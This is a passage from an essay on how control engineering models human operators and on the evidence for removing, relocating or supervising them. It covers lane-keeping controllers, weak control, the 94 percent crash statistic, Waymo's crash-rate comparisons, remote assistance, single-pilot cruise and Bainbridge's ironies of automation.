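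The complaint about adaptation is more surprising, since adaptation is the crossover model's main result. The model describes how a practised person controls each plant once they have adapted to it, but not how they change from one way of controlling to another. Mulder and colleagues consider this a serious gap, because adaptability is "often the only reason humans are kept in the control loop" as automation spreads.

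They report some early work on the missing part. In one tracking experiment, the plant changed midway from something like the second row of the table to something like the third. The operator should then respond less to the error and more to its rate of change. Estimates from three runs showed both shifts, but the shifts came later than the ideal response and varied considerably between runs. That delay matters if the operator is kept to cope when the plant suddenly behaves differently.

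When the task allows it, people also do more than react to error, and a model built on the error alone would miss this ability. When they can see the target's path ahead, they appear to steer mainly by a point 0.6 to 2 seconds ahead, and some add a quicker response to a nearer point. Twelve people following a target that moved in predictable straight ramps combined feedback with feedforward, and four of them showed signs of anticipating its course.

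These criticisms come from researchers who want more complete models of a competent person, and who present much of their own laboratories' work as the way forward. The criticisms are not evidence that the field regards the operator as something to remove, but they do suggest that engineers know least about the ability that is most often the reason for having a human operator.

### The person as a disturbance

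In the models described so far, the person closes the control loop. When a lane-keeping system closes it instead, the driver's role in the equations changes.

Let y be the car's distance to the right of the lane's centre, in metres. Suppose that the controller moves the car back towards the centre at a speed proportional to that distance, and that something else pushes it to the right at speed d. (A real car has to turn before it can move sideways, but the simplification does not affect the argument.) Then

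dy/dt = −k · y + d

With k = 2 per second, a car that is 0.5 metres off centre moves back at 1 metre per second. If the driver steers steadily to the right, adding d = 1 metre per second, the car stops drifting when the two effects balance, at y = d/k = 0.5 metres. The driver can move the car further only by steering harder.

An integral term, as in cruise control, takes away even that half metre:

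dy/dt = −k · y − k_i · ∫ y dt + d

The car can now settle only at y = 0. With k_i = 1 per second squared, the car moves 37 centimetres to the right in the first second. After five seconds it is within 4 centimetres of the centre, although the driver is still steering right. If the driver then lets go, the stored correction carries the car 37 centimetres to the left before it returns.

A driver would want this if d is a crosswind, but it is dangerous if d is a deliberate swerve round a cyclist. As with the accelerator and the slope, the controller cannot distinguish the two, because d represents the size of the push but not the reason for it. Changing k or k_i cannot supply that information, and a larger k only makes the controller resist both more strongly.

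Some engineers do model people in roughly this way. *"Weak" Control for Human-in-the-loop Systems* (Inoue and Gupta, 2018) cites two earlier works that represent people as uncertainties or constraints and propose ways of compensating for their "negative actions". The team at the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute that complained about models of the human as a disturbance planned to replace them with a model of how operators think. Knowing more about people in general does not tell a designer what a particular driver is about to do, and the team's plan still required the methods for checking the interface to handle a user who is "mostly unknown, uncertain, highly variable or poorly modeled".

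A disturbance model can be a careful choice because it assumes little about the person. An engineer who wants to show that a lane-keeping system stays stable whatever the driver does can assume only that the driver's input has some maximum size. The proof then holds whether the driver is skilled, drunk or asleep. A proof that relied on a more specific driver model would be less useful if that model turned out to be wrong. But proving that the car stays stable does not settle whether the controller should cancel the driver's input, which the equation above does by default.

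### Modelling the driver instead

A car can at least distinguish a driver from the wind, because the driver's effort passes through the steering column, where a sensor can measure it. Nguyen, Sentouh and colleagues (2020), in *Shared Lateral Control with On-Line Adaptation of the Automation Degree*, use such a measurement in a steering assistant that shares the wheel with the driver. Their starting equation is

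dx/dt = A · x + B · (T_c + T_d) + B_w · w

Here x is the state of the car, including its position in the lane and its steering angle. T_c is the assistant's steering torque, T_d is the driver's, and w is a side wind. The matrices A, B and B_w describe how the state, the torques and the wind affect the car. The wind is the disturbance and has its own term. The driver's torque appears beside the assistant's and acts on the car in the same way.

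An engineer who stopped there and left T_d unknown would have another disturbance. Nguyen and colleagues instead calculate it from two angles that the driver sees, one to a near point on the road and one to a far point:

T_d = K_1 · θ_near + K_2 · θ_far

The gains K_1 and K_2 describe the driver's style, and the researchers estimate them from data. Both angles depend on the car's position and motion, so the formula can go into the matrix A. The driver is then part of the plant that the assistant is designed for, and T_d is no longer a separate input.

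The assistant also varies its help on a scale from 0.25 to 1, giving the most when the driver is doing very little or working very hard, and the least in between. In simulation, a side force of 1,200 newtons pushed the car for six seconds at 54 km/h. The assistant and the simulated driver steered together, and the car stayed close to its line.

The driver's intention is still hard to represent. Nguyen and colleagues want the assistant to leave drivers free to change lanes or avoid an obstacle it has not detected. But they measure the driver's activity from a monitor of the driver's state and the size, but not the direction, of the driver's torque. A strong pull on the wheel therefore increases the assistance whether the driver is struggling to stay in a bend or leaving the lane on purpose. They also note that the assistant's torque easily reaches its limit in a lane change because it is compensating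 for the driver's torque. The design treats drivers as partners when they behave as its formula predicts, but it can still resist them when they have a good reason to act differently.

### Four templates and a set of choices

Engineers now call systems in which computers, physical equipment and people affect one another cyber-physical-human systems. One example is an electricity grid with households that can shift their demand. *Human-in-the-Loop Control and Cyber–Physical–Human Systems* (Samad, 2023) surveys applications from aircraft and buildings to healthcare, and sorts the ways of including a person in a control system into four templates.

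The first template is human-in-the-plant. The name suggests that the person is part of what the controller acts on, like the occupants of a heated building. In human-in-the-controller, the person does the controlling, as McRuer's pilots did. Human–machine control symbiosis suggests a shared task, such as steering with an assistant. The last template, humans-in-multiagent-loops, fits systems with many people and many machines, such as city traffic that includes self-driving cars.

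None of Samad's four templates is called "human as disturbance". Because he was classifying the whole field, this is mild evidence against the charge that control engineering treats people as disturbances. The first template comes closest, since a heating controller can treat an occupant's body heat or open window as a disturbance without harming anyone. But the same occupant also sets the thermostat, so one template may not be enough to describe a person. Samad also discusses the need to model how people make decisions, and a list of positions in a diagram cannot do that.

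Inoue and Gupta suggest a different way of dealing with people whose decisions an engineer cannot predict. In what they call weak control, the controller issues a set of permitted commands instead of the single command issued in ordinary control, and a person picks one. The person can choose for any reason, such as cost, habit or intuition, and the designer does not need to know which.

The simplest version starts from a single recommended value and allows a fixed percentage either side of it. If a grid controller recommends that a factory cut its demand by 10 kilowatts, a 20 percent margin lets the factory choose any cut between 8 and 12. Another version lets people trade. If the recommended cuts are 10 kilowatts for one household and 6 for its neighbour, they can settle on 9 and 7, or 11 and 5, as long as the total remains 16. This gives the neighbours more flexibility together but less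 independence, because they have to agree.

Feedback would normally make such freedom risky, because each choice changes the plant's output, which changes the next set of permitted choices. Inoue and Gupta prevent this by giving the controller a model of the plant and a record of what the person chose. The controller calculates how each choice should have affected the output and subtracts that effect from the measurement. It then corrects only for outside disturbances, so the person's choices no longer change the next permitted set. Inoue and Gupta prove that the system is then stable for every sequence of choices within the permitted sets.

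The proof requires the plant to be stable without control, which rules out anything like the Wright brothers' aircraft. It also requires the controller's model to match the plant, the person to decide quickly compared with the plant's movement, and every choice to come from the permitted set. Stability here means only that bounded disturbances do not produce runaway responses, so a designer who wants to prevent collisions has to build that into the set separately. A wider set also reduces performance, so the designer has to decide in advance how much accuracy to give up for the person's freedom.

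Inoue and Gupta point out that their problem is mathematically a robust control problem, in which the person's choice takes the place usually given to uncertainty about the plant. The person is as unpredictable in these equations as in the lane-keeping example, but the purpose is the opposite, because the designer deliberately makes room for the uncertainty for the person's benefit. Inoue and Gupta also add a procedure that learns people's preferences from their past choices and reshapes the set to suit them, which they tested in a numerical experiment. An engineer can therefore represent a person as an unknown quantity without having to suppress what the person does.

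### How far the charge fits

Cummings's charge is too broad if it means that control theory has no other way of representing people. Engineers have modelled operators as controllers since Tustin's work on gunners, and the best-known result of that research is a law about how well people adapt. The charge is fairer as a description of how engineers often design automatic systems. When a machine closes the loop, they can complete the mathematics most easily by treating the person as an outside input.

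Like the disturbance model, the more respectful models of the operator cannot represent a person who sees that the goal is wrong. In a tracking experiment, someone else has chosen the target, and the operator's only job is to follow it. The crossover model describes how skilfully the operator does so. A driver who leaves the lane to avoid a cyclist would count as a poor tracker in the crossover model and as a disturbance in the disturbance model. To represent the driver's decision properly, the designer would have to include the cyclist in the model.

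A disturbance model can justify resisting a driver's input, tolerating it or, as in weak control, accommodating it. None of these equations justifies removing the operator, which requires evidence about how well people and machines perform the task.

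## The case for removing the operator

The usual argument for removing the operator starts from accident records, and it has four steps.

1. People react slowly, perform unevenly, get tired and lose concentration.
2. Operator error plays a part in most accidents.
3. Machines don't get tired or distracted.
4. Replacing the operator with a machine would therefore prevent most accidents.

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), describes Uber's plan for a network of air taxis. Uber named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that the safest course was to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible.

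Nobody seriously disputes that people have these weaknesses. Even the trained, motivated operators in the tracking experiments needed between about 0.2 and 0.3 seconds to respond to a simple display, and they had nothing else to do. But the conclusion needs more than that, because removing operators also removes whatever they did well, and the machine brings faults of its own. Let E be the accidents that operators now cause and a machine would avoid. Let M be the new accidents that the machine's own faults would cause, and S the accidents that operators now prevent and the machine would not. Removal reduces the number of accidents only if

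E > M + S

Accident records help estimate E but contain almost nothing about S, because prevented accidents are rarely reported. M stays uncertain until the machine has run for a long time without an operator.

### The 94 percent figure

The best-known estimate of operator error, that drivers cause 94 percent of road crashes, is broader than the claim in its source. The source is *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page statistical brief from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency.

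Between 2005 and 2007, NHTSA's researchers investigated 5,470 crashes at the scene and weighted this sample to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. For each crash, they normally chose one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash happen. They assigned it to the driver in 94 percent of crashes (plus or minus 2.2 percentage points), and to the vehicle and the environment in 2 percent each. They could not determine the critical reason in the rest.

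NHTSA says the critical reason is often the last failure in a chain of events and is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as an assignment of fault. Suppose a driver takes a badly designed bend too fast on worn tyres. Speed may be the last failure, so the crash counts towards the 94 percent, even though a better road or better tyres might also have prevented it. The researchers also did not inspect the vehicles in detail and mostly recorded faults they could see from outside, so NHTSA cautions that the vehicle figures may not reflect internal defects.

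The number is often quoted without the warning. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) criticises this practice. Even Visual Expert, a website sceptical of such figures, reports the NHTSA finding as the share of crashes in which human error "was involved", which is not what the agency measured. The site also cites a 1979 study that put the contribution of driver error at 92.6 percent.

Even if correctly worded, the 94 percent claim would be weak support for removing the operator, because it gives a share of crashes, not a crash rate. People drove practically every car on the road in 2005, so nearly every crash involved a driver whose error could be the last failure before it. If drivers, roads and vehicles all became ten times safer, the share could stay at 94 percent. If software drove every car, software would probably account for the last failure in most of the remaining crashes.

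NHTSA classed about 41 percent of the driver errors as failures of recognition, such as distraction or not looking properly. Another 33 percent were poor decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions or misjudging a gap. Poor execution, such as overcorrecting, made up 11 percent, and sleep and similar conditions made up 7 percent. A machine that monitors the road continuously could plausibly avoid many of the recognition failures. It has less of an advantage in decisions, because software can also misjudge a gap or wrongly predict what another driver will do.

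### Saves that leave no record

Analysts similarly implicate human error in up to 80 percent of aviation accidents. Holbrook and colleagues note that people have used this figure to justify reducing or eliminating the role of pilots.

They compare the problem with a wartime story about the statistician Abraham Wald. Analysts had mapped the bullet holes in returning aircraft and planned to armour the places with the most holes. Wald advised armouring the places without any, because aircraft hit there had not returned. Whereas the analysts had seen only the aircraft that survived, aviation safety investigators examine the few flights that fail and give little attention to the millions that succeed.

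Holbrook and colleagues report an aviation working group's finding that crews have to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of flights, and that in most cases they recover without any trouble. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from the US airline pilots' union, combines this with worldwide jet records for 2007 to 2016, which show about 629,000 successful flights for each accident. Twenty percent of those flights is about 126,000 interventions per accident. If human error contributes to 80 percent of accidents, there are about 157,000 interventions for every accident involving human error.

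ALPA has an obvious interest in this number, and not every intervention prevents an accident. Many malfunctions are minor, and automation could deal with some of them. However, the calculation does give a break-even point. If just one malfunction in 157,000 would have ended in an accident without the crew, pilots would prevent as many accidents this way as their errors contribute to. That rate is low, though these figures don't establish that the actual rate is at least as high. The calculation also leaves out what crews do about bad weather, a closed runway or an autopilot that behaves unexpectedly.

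Even when researchers have data on ordinary flights, they may not be able to tell whether a crew prevented a problem or made an error. A study that Holbrook and colleagues describe examined more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports. Only 12.4 percent kept fully to the published arrival procedure, meaning within 300 feet of its altitude limits and a mile of its centre line. The crews of the other flights may have been careless or avoiding storms, and the flight track alone does not show which.

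Pilots and controllers rarely report such adjustments, partly because they regard them as ordinary work. NASA's team drew on the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who contrasts two approaches to variable human performance. The first treats it as a threat to minimise, which is close to the view Cummings attributes to controls engineers, while the second treats it as how people keep an imperfect system working. The two approaches are complementary, and Holbrook and colleagues accept that studying errors remains valuable.

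Studying the problems pilots solve every day would also help people who want full autonomy, because an engineer who doesn't know what those problems are cannot build a machine to solve them. Holbrook and Null (2023) add in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* that a design meant to protect a system from "error-prone" people can take away their ability to intervene.

### Driverless cars as a test

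The way to test whether removing the operator makes a system safer is to run it without one and measure the total accident rate. That rate reflects the operator errors avoided, the machine's own errors and the accidents an operator would have prevented. The 94 percent and 157,000 figures are not enough to settle the question. Waymo's driverless taxis are the largest test of this kind with good mileage data.

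*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent peer-reviewed comparison. It is Waymo's own research and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The benchmarks come from police-reported crashes and mileage records. According to a summary quoted by Human Progress, the cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers in the same areas, 92 percent fewer crashes with pedestrians and 82 percent fewer with cyclists.

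Waymo has since applied the same methods to much more driving, and its public figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Regardless of fault, its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82 percent rarer, and crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95 percent rarer.

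| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The pattern fits the engineers' explanation. The reductions are very large for crashes that a driver avoids by watching for others, obeying signals and staying on the road. They are smallest for rear-end crashes, many of which begin with a mistake by the driver behind, who is still human.

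Chance cannot explain differences of this size. The serious-injury figure is the least certain, because the published reduction implies only three crashes when about 58 were expected. A standard 95 percent interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the benchmark is exact, the true reduction is between about 85 and 99 percent. For all injury crashes, where the count is about 183, the same calculation gives 79 to 85 percent.

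Those intervals account for chance but not bias, so independent research matters more than greater precision. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is one independent study, covering 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Their paper is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review.

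Any such comparison is difficult because companies have to report even tiny bumps, while people fail to report around half of all crashes. To deal with this, Teoh and colleagues read accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. They found that only 22 percent of the crashes met this test or might have. Waymo's cars, driving without a person at the wheel, were in 64 of those crashes, which is 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from about 59 to 75 percent, again treating the human rate as exact. Any errors in judging the accounts would widen that range.

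Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they did human-driven cars, which counts against the worry that cautious driving makes driverless cars more likely to be hit from behind.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the reduction in crash rate varied by city, from 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles to only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in San Francisco, but its figure is for injury crashes over a longer period, while the IIHS figure includes crashes that damaged only property. Police and drivers may also treat minor crashes differently from city to city. These results differ too much for a single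 percentage to represent the safety benefit.

### How fair the comparison is

A fair comparison requires the cars and the people to have done the same kind of driving. Both analyses exclude motorways from the human figures because the driverless cars did not use them during the period IIHS studied. Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages, it can't adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities has much snow. The results therefore apply to driverless taxis on city streets in mild climates.

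Part of the reduction in injuries could come from having fewer people in the car rather than from better driving, because a driverless taxi often travels empty, while a car with a driver always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. The airbag figure is a useful check because it depends much less on how many people are in the car, and it shows the same 82 percent reduction.

Waymo also adjusts the injury-crash rate for human drivers upward to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo does not adjust the rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so if people fail to report some of those, the published reductions for them are too small.

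Deaths are much harder to assess. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their data, but zero in 50 million miles is weak evidence. By a common rule of thumb, the highest rate compatible with zero events is three divided by the distance driven, which here is 6 per 100 million miles. The American average is a little over one death per 100 million miles. A fleet with no deaths would need to drive roughly 250 million miles to show that its rate was below that average, and Waymo has only recently driven that far. Waymo's published figures combine deaths with serious injuries, which gives a firmer estimate but does not isolate deaths.

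Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the area, including drunk and exhausted ones and those in old cars. That is the right comparison for estimating how a city's crashes would change if driverless taxis replaced average driving. It does not show that the machine is better than a sober professional in a new car with automatic braking. Waymo acknowledges that a comparison with such drivers would be a harder test, but says there is no public mileage data from which to calculate crash rates for taxi and ride-hailing drivers, or for sober drivers alone.

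The findings also cover only one company. The IIHS data include 50 crashes of Cruise vehicles that people would probably have reported, but Cruise did not publish its mileage, so nobody can calculate a comparable rate. In 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then, through a failure of its own, dragged her along the road. The loss of public confidence ended the programme. Waymo has had serious incidents as well. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, opened an inquiry after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

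Crash rates also exclude some harms, such as a death caused by a delayed ambulance. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) lists driverless cars that blocked emergency vehicles, passed school buses and parked in cycle lanes. It also cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15 percent more time driving without passengers than Uber and Lyft cars with drivers, which adds traffic.

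None of this comes close to reversing the main result, since an 82 percent reduction could shrink considerably and still be a large improvement. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from the association of state road-safety officials, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the human record, which is a fair point about standards. The evidence now supports the claim that, in ordinary city driving by Waymo, removing the driver prevents more crashes than it causes.

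### The people behind a driverless car

Waymo may have removed the driver without removing all human involvement. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an earlier paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues on the first 7.1 million miles, describes a service without a human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely". Cummings told Physics Today that all self-driving cars have remote operators who are "babysitting them". Both statements can be true, because a remote operator can help a car without driving it.

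*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over a data link and has to watch the road continuously. In remote assistance, the car keeps control and the person gives advice. The person may identify an object that the car does not recognise, approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes, or suggest another, such as crossing a solid line to get round an obstacle. Some remote staff can also order a car to stop or let it continue.

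Germany, the UK and the US all allowed some form of remote support by early 2025, but Germany still prohibited remote driving. Teoh and colleagues found that the remote operator category in US federal crash reports does not separate people who control a vehicle from people who only assist it. Every crash in that category involved Cruise, while Waymo's driverless crashes all appeared under "none".

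A control centre needs other staff too. In Wolf and colleagues' framework, a fleet manager oversees many vehicles, deals with emergencies and passes driving problems to a remote operator, who handles one car at a time. If remote help fails, a field worker goes out to move the car. One paper they cite argues that one person cannot watch the fleet while helping an individual car, because understanding a traffic situation takes too much attention.

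Both the economics and the main weakness of the arrangement depend on how many cars share each remote worker. In an imaginary fleet of 1,000 cars, each car drives for an hour between requests for help, and each request takes one minute. About 17 workers are busy at any time, so a company with 25 on duty has more than it needs. If a power cut then puts out the traffic lights, and each car needs help after only five minutes of driving, the 25 workers can still answer only 25 requests a minute. Each car therefore gets help once every 40 minutes, driving for five of those minutes and standing still for 35.

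Something like this happened in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped to wait for their remote operators. Cummings, a critic of the industry, describes it only briefly. She gives no numbers of cars or staff, so her account does not show whether Waymo had too few people or its cars asked for help too readily. Human drivers can each decide how to cross a junction when the traffic lights are out, but Waymo's cars relied on a shared support team. Such a team is affordable only because the cars seldom need it at the same time, and a power cut makes them all need it at once.

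The episode also shows a problem with the usual safe fallback, in which a driverless car stops somewhere stable when it can't continue. This is normally sensible for a single car, but when a whole fleet does it on the same evening, the stationary cars become a hazard for everybody else, including the fire brigade. Such an evening would barely affect a crash rate per mile, since the cars cover few miles and hit nothing.

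### One pilot in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have made a more modest proposal, in which one pilot would stay at the controls during cruise on long flights while the other slept. The European aviation regulator, EASA, commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents the results, which draw on earlier research, interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments.

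Much of what the researchers found concerns work the second pilot does just by being there. In one simulation study, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had fallen ill. A pilot can also pick up subtle signs such as sweating or an illogical action. The researchers judged that existing sensors could not do this as reliably. The second pilot also checks the first one's decisions. In one simulator scenario, the pilot flying chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned to the cockpit.

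The other pilot may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after being woken. But pilots in the simulator found it hard to stay out of decisions for a fixed recovery period, and some called such a rule unrealistic. Each solo period would also last 120 to 150 minutes, during which the lone pilot could not leave the seat. Healthy pilots go to the toilet on average a little more than every two hours.

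The study concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This is weaker than a finding that solo cruise is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. EASA responded by concentrating on new cockpit technology for two-pilot flights. It will consider smaller crews only if that technology first proves beneficial on those flights.

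That caution makes sense for aviation even though cities have let driverless taxis learn on public streets. Cars crash often enough for researchers to see an improvement within a few years. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, where one operation in ten million ends in a fatal accident, the effect of a safety measure can take up to six years to appear in the statistics. An airline that removed a pilot and judged the decision by the accident record would wait a long time for an answer, and would learn it from crashes. A car in trouble can also usually stop, while an aircraft in cruise has to keep flying until a person or an automated system lands it.

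### Removed or only moved

Military drones are the clearest example of relocating an operator rather than removing one. A pilot and a sensor operator control the uncrewed MQ-9 from the ground. Other people launch it, maintain it and study its video, and long missions need several shifts of crew. Moving the pilot out of the aircraft protects them, which is a large benefit in war, but the pilot's job remains and now depends on a data link to the aircraft.

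A practical test of whether automation has removed the operator or only relocated them is what the machine does when nobody responds to a request for help. A thermostat keeps heating the house, so it has replaced the person who tended the fire. A Waymo car drives most of its miles without help, and for those miles it has replaced the driver. When it stops at a junction and waits for help, a person still does part of the driver's job, with less information than a driver would have and with other cars waiting for help.

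Removing the operator therefore works best where a machine can handle nearly all situations itself, can reach a safe state in the rest, and fails often enough in small ways for engineers to measure whether it is improving. City driving now meets those conditions fairly well on an ordinary day. Cruise flight with one pilot on duty while the other sleeps does not yet meet the second condition, because if the pilot on duty falls ill, the other must land the aircraft while half asleep.

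When the operator has only moved to a remote site, the safety case has to cover how many machines each worker serves, how long workers take to respond, and what happens when all the machines need help at once. Regulators could start by separating remote drivers from remote advisers on the crash report form. The form currently puts both in the same category, so researchers cannot use it to find out which of them was helping when a car crashed.

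## The operator who is left to supervise

Many automated systems still have a human operator, such as a pilot watching an autopilot or a driver watching a lane-keeping system. The machine does the routine work, and the operator has to notice when it fails and take over. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why the operator may be unable to do this, even though designers often regard having someone there as the cautious choice.

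### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works. Her paper appeared four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, recalls in a 2017 tribute with the same main title, *Ironies of Automation*, that managers, designers and regulators reacted to the accident by calling for operators to be removed from such systems. He counts her paper among those that explained why this would make matters worse.

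Bainbridge's argument begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and wants to remove them from the system. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. Bainbridge gave no figures because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish numbers so hard to interpret.

The designer then automates every task that seems possible to automate, and the operator keeps the rest. Nobody chose these remaining tasks because people are good at them, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them. Lee and Seppelt add in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that designers tend to automate the easy tasks first. A flight management computer saves pilots effort in level flight, when they have little to do, but they may have to reprogram it while they prepare to land.

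One of the remaining tasks is monitoring, which people do badly. Laboratory studies had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display on which very little happened. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking the computer's decisions as it makes them is harder still. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because designers install the computer to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can.

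Good control can also hide a fault. If a car's engine slowly loses power, the cruise controller opens the throttle further to hold the speed at 72 km/h. The driver may notice nothing until the throttle reaches its limit. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can camouflage failures in this way and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

An operator who takes over needs skills that have faded during supervision. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Without practice, people become less precise in how strongly and when they act, which the crossover model represents as gain and delay. An experienced operator who has spent years watching may therefore perform like a beginner. If the process starts to swing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant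 or their own handling.

The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no such preparation, and the emergency probably calls for unusual actions.

Operators get less practice at handling failures as automation becomes more reliable. If the automation fails once in 10,000 hours and each operator works 1,600 hours a year, an operator will face a failure about once every six years. If engineers make the automation ten times more reliable, most operators will never face one in their careers. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

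Her paper is only a few pages long, and much of it applies general psychology to supervisors instead of measuring them. For example, the plant studies she cites compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones and did not follow anyone as their skill faded. Later evidence supports some of her claims better than others.

### Five problems with different remedies

Inattention is only one of five problems that can keep a supervisor from stepping in, and people often confuse them.

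| Problem | What goes wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of vigilance | The operator stops noticing rare signals | Alarms, breaks, a more varied task |
| Loss of situation awareness | The operator does not know what the system is doing or where it is heading | Better displays, time to catch up |
| Loss of skill | The operator can no longer perform the task well | Practice |
| Over-reliance | The operator trusts the machine more than it deserves | Displays that show when data are poor |
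| Mode confusion | The operator misunderstands what the machine is set to do | Fewer modes, clearer indications |

Cummings has studied vigilance in a driving simulator. She told Physics Today that her team measured people's brain activity for four hours and that on average it dropped after about 20 minutes, even when they were doing the driving. The result shows the effect of a long drive, but not how much automation adds to it.

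Lower brain activity also does not always mean worse performance. In a seven-hour simulated drive described in *Advancements in Fatigue Detection*, people did worse on a visual attention test as the hours passed, while the level of oxygenated blood in part of the brain rose. Seven of the eight participants showed this pattern.

Researchers can measure the effect of automation by comparing the same people driving and supervising. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (2021) covers three simulator studies with 59 people. Each person spent about 48 minutes driving and another 48 watching the car drive itself, in random order. The researchers recorded brain activity and the slow rolling eye movements that people make as they drift towards sleep. As the title indicates, supervising brought out sleepiness that driving masked.

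Drone crews work shifts of up to 12 hours and spend most of that time waiting, according to MIT News. In *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, an experiment by Cummings's group, people supervised simulated drones for four hours and had to act only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They became less able to keep their attention on the task, although their reaction times generally decreased too.

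Distraction hurt results less than one might expect. New Atlas reports that the group's simulation needed human input 5 percent of the time and that operators kept themselves busy for 11 percent. The best scorers concentrated throughout, but the next best did nearly as well while distracted about 30 percent of the time. *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, from the same line of research at MIT, likewise found that operators spent most of their time distracted without necessarily performing worse. Distraction alone is therefore a poor measure of failure. However, a delayed response matters less for a drone that can circle while it waits than for a car in traffic.

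An attentive supervisor can still lack situation awareness, the knowledge of what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next. People who control a system by hand gain much of this knowledge by acting and seeing the result. Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system manually detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller. Lee and Seppelt describe how paper mill operators who were moved from the plant floor to control rooms lost physical cues that many had relied on, such as vibrations, sounds and smells. Remote staff who answer calls from driverless cars also start without such cues.

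Skill fades over a much longer time, so it is harder to study. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigator BEA, covers the loss of Air France flight 447 and illustrates how little practice a normal job can provide. In the six months before the accident, the copilot who was flying had logged 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If we assume that each take-off and landing involved five minutes of flying by hand, he had practised for less than three hours, or under 1 percent of his flying time. The figures don't prove that he had lost a skill, since he may never have acquired much skill in flying by hand at cruising altitude.

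The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a standard example of over-reliance. Its navigation system lost the satellite signal and began to estimate the ship's position from speed and heading. The electronic chart kept showing the ship on course while the ship drifted many miles away. Lee and Seppelt write that the crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours and ignored indications from other boats, lights on the shore and changes in the colour of the water. The ship then ran aground.

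The *Royal Majesty*'s crew understandably trusted the chart, since it was nearly always right. Lee and Seppelt call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. The chart gave the crew no sign that they should trust it less, because it looked the same whether the position came from satellites or from an estimate.

Mode confusion can affect alert, skilled people. In slides from 2017, Cummings describes 20 Boeing 737 pilots who tried to name the three ways of disengaging approach mode, in which the autopilot follows radio beams towards the runway. Seven pilots named none, seven named one, three named two and three named all three. Fourteen named a method that does not exist, so at least seven of the pilots who knew a correct method also believed a false one. Cummings gives no source for the test, and a pilot who fails such a quiz might still press the right button in a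 cockpit.

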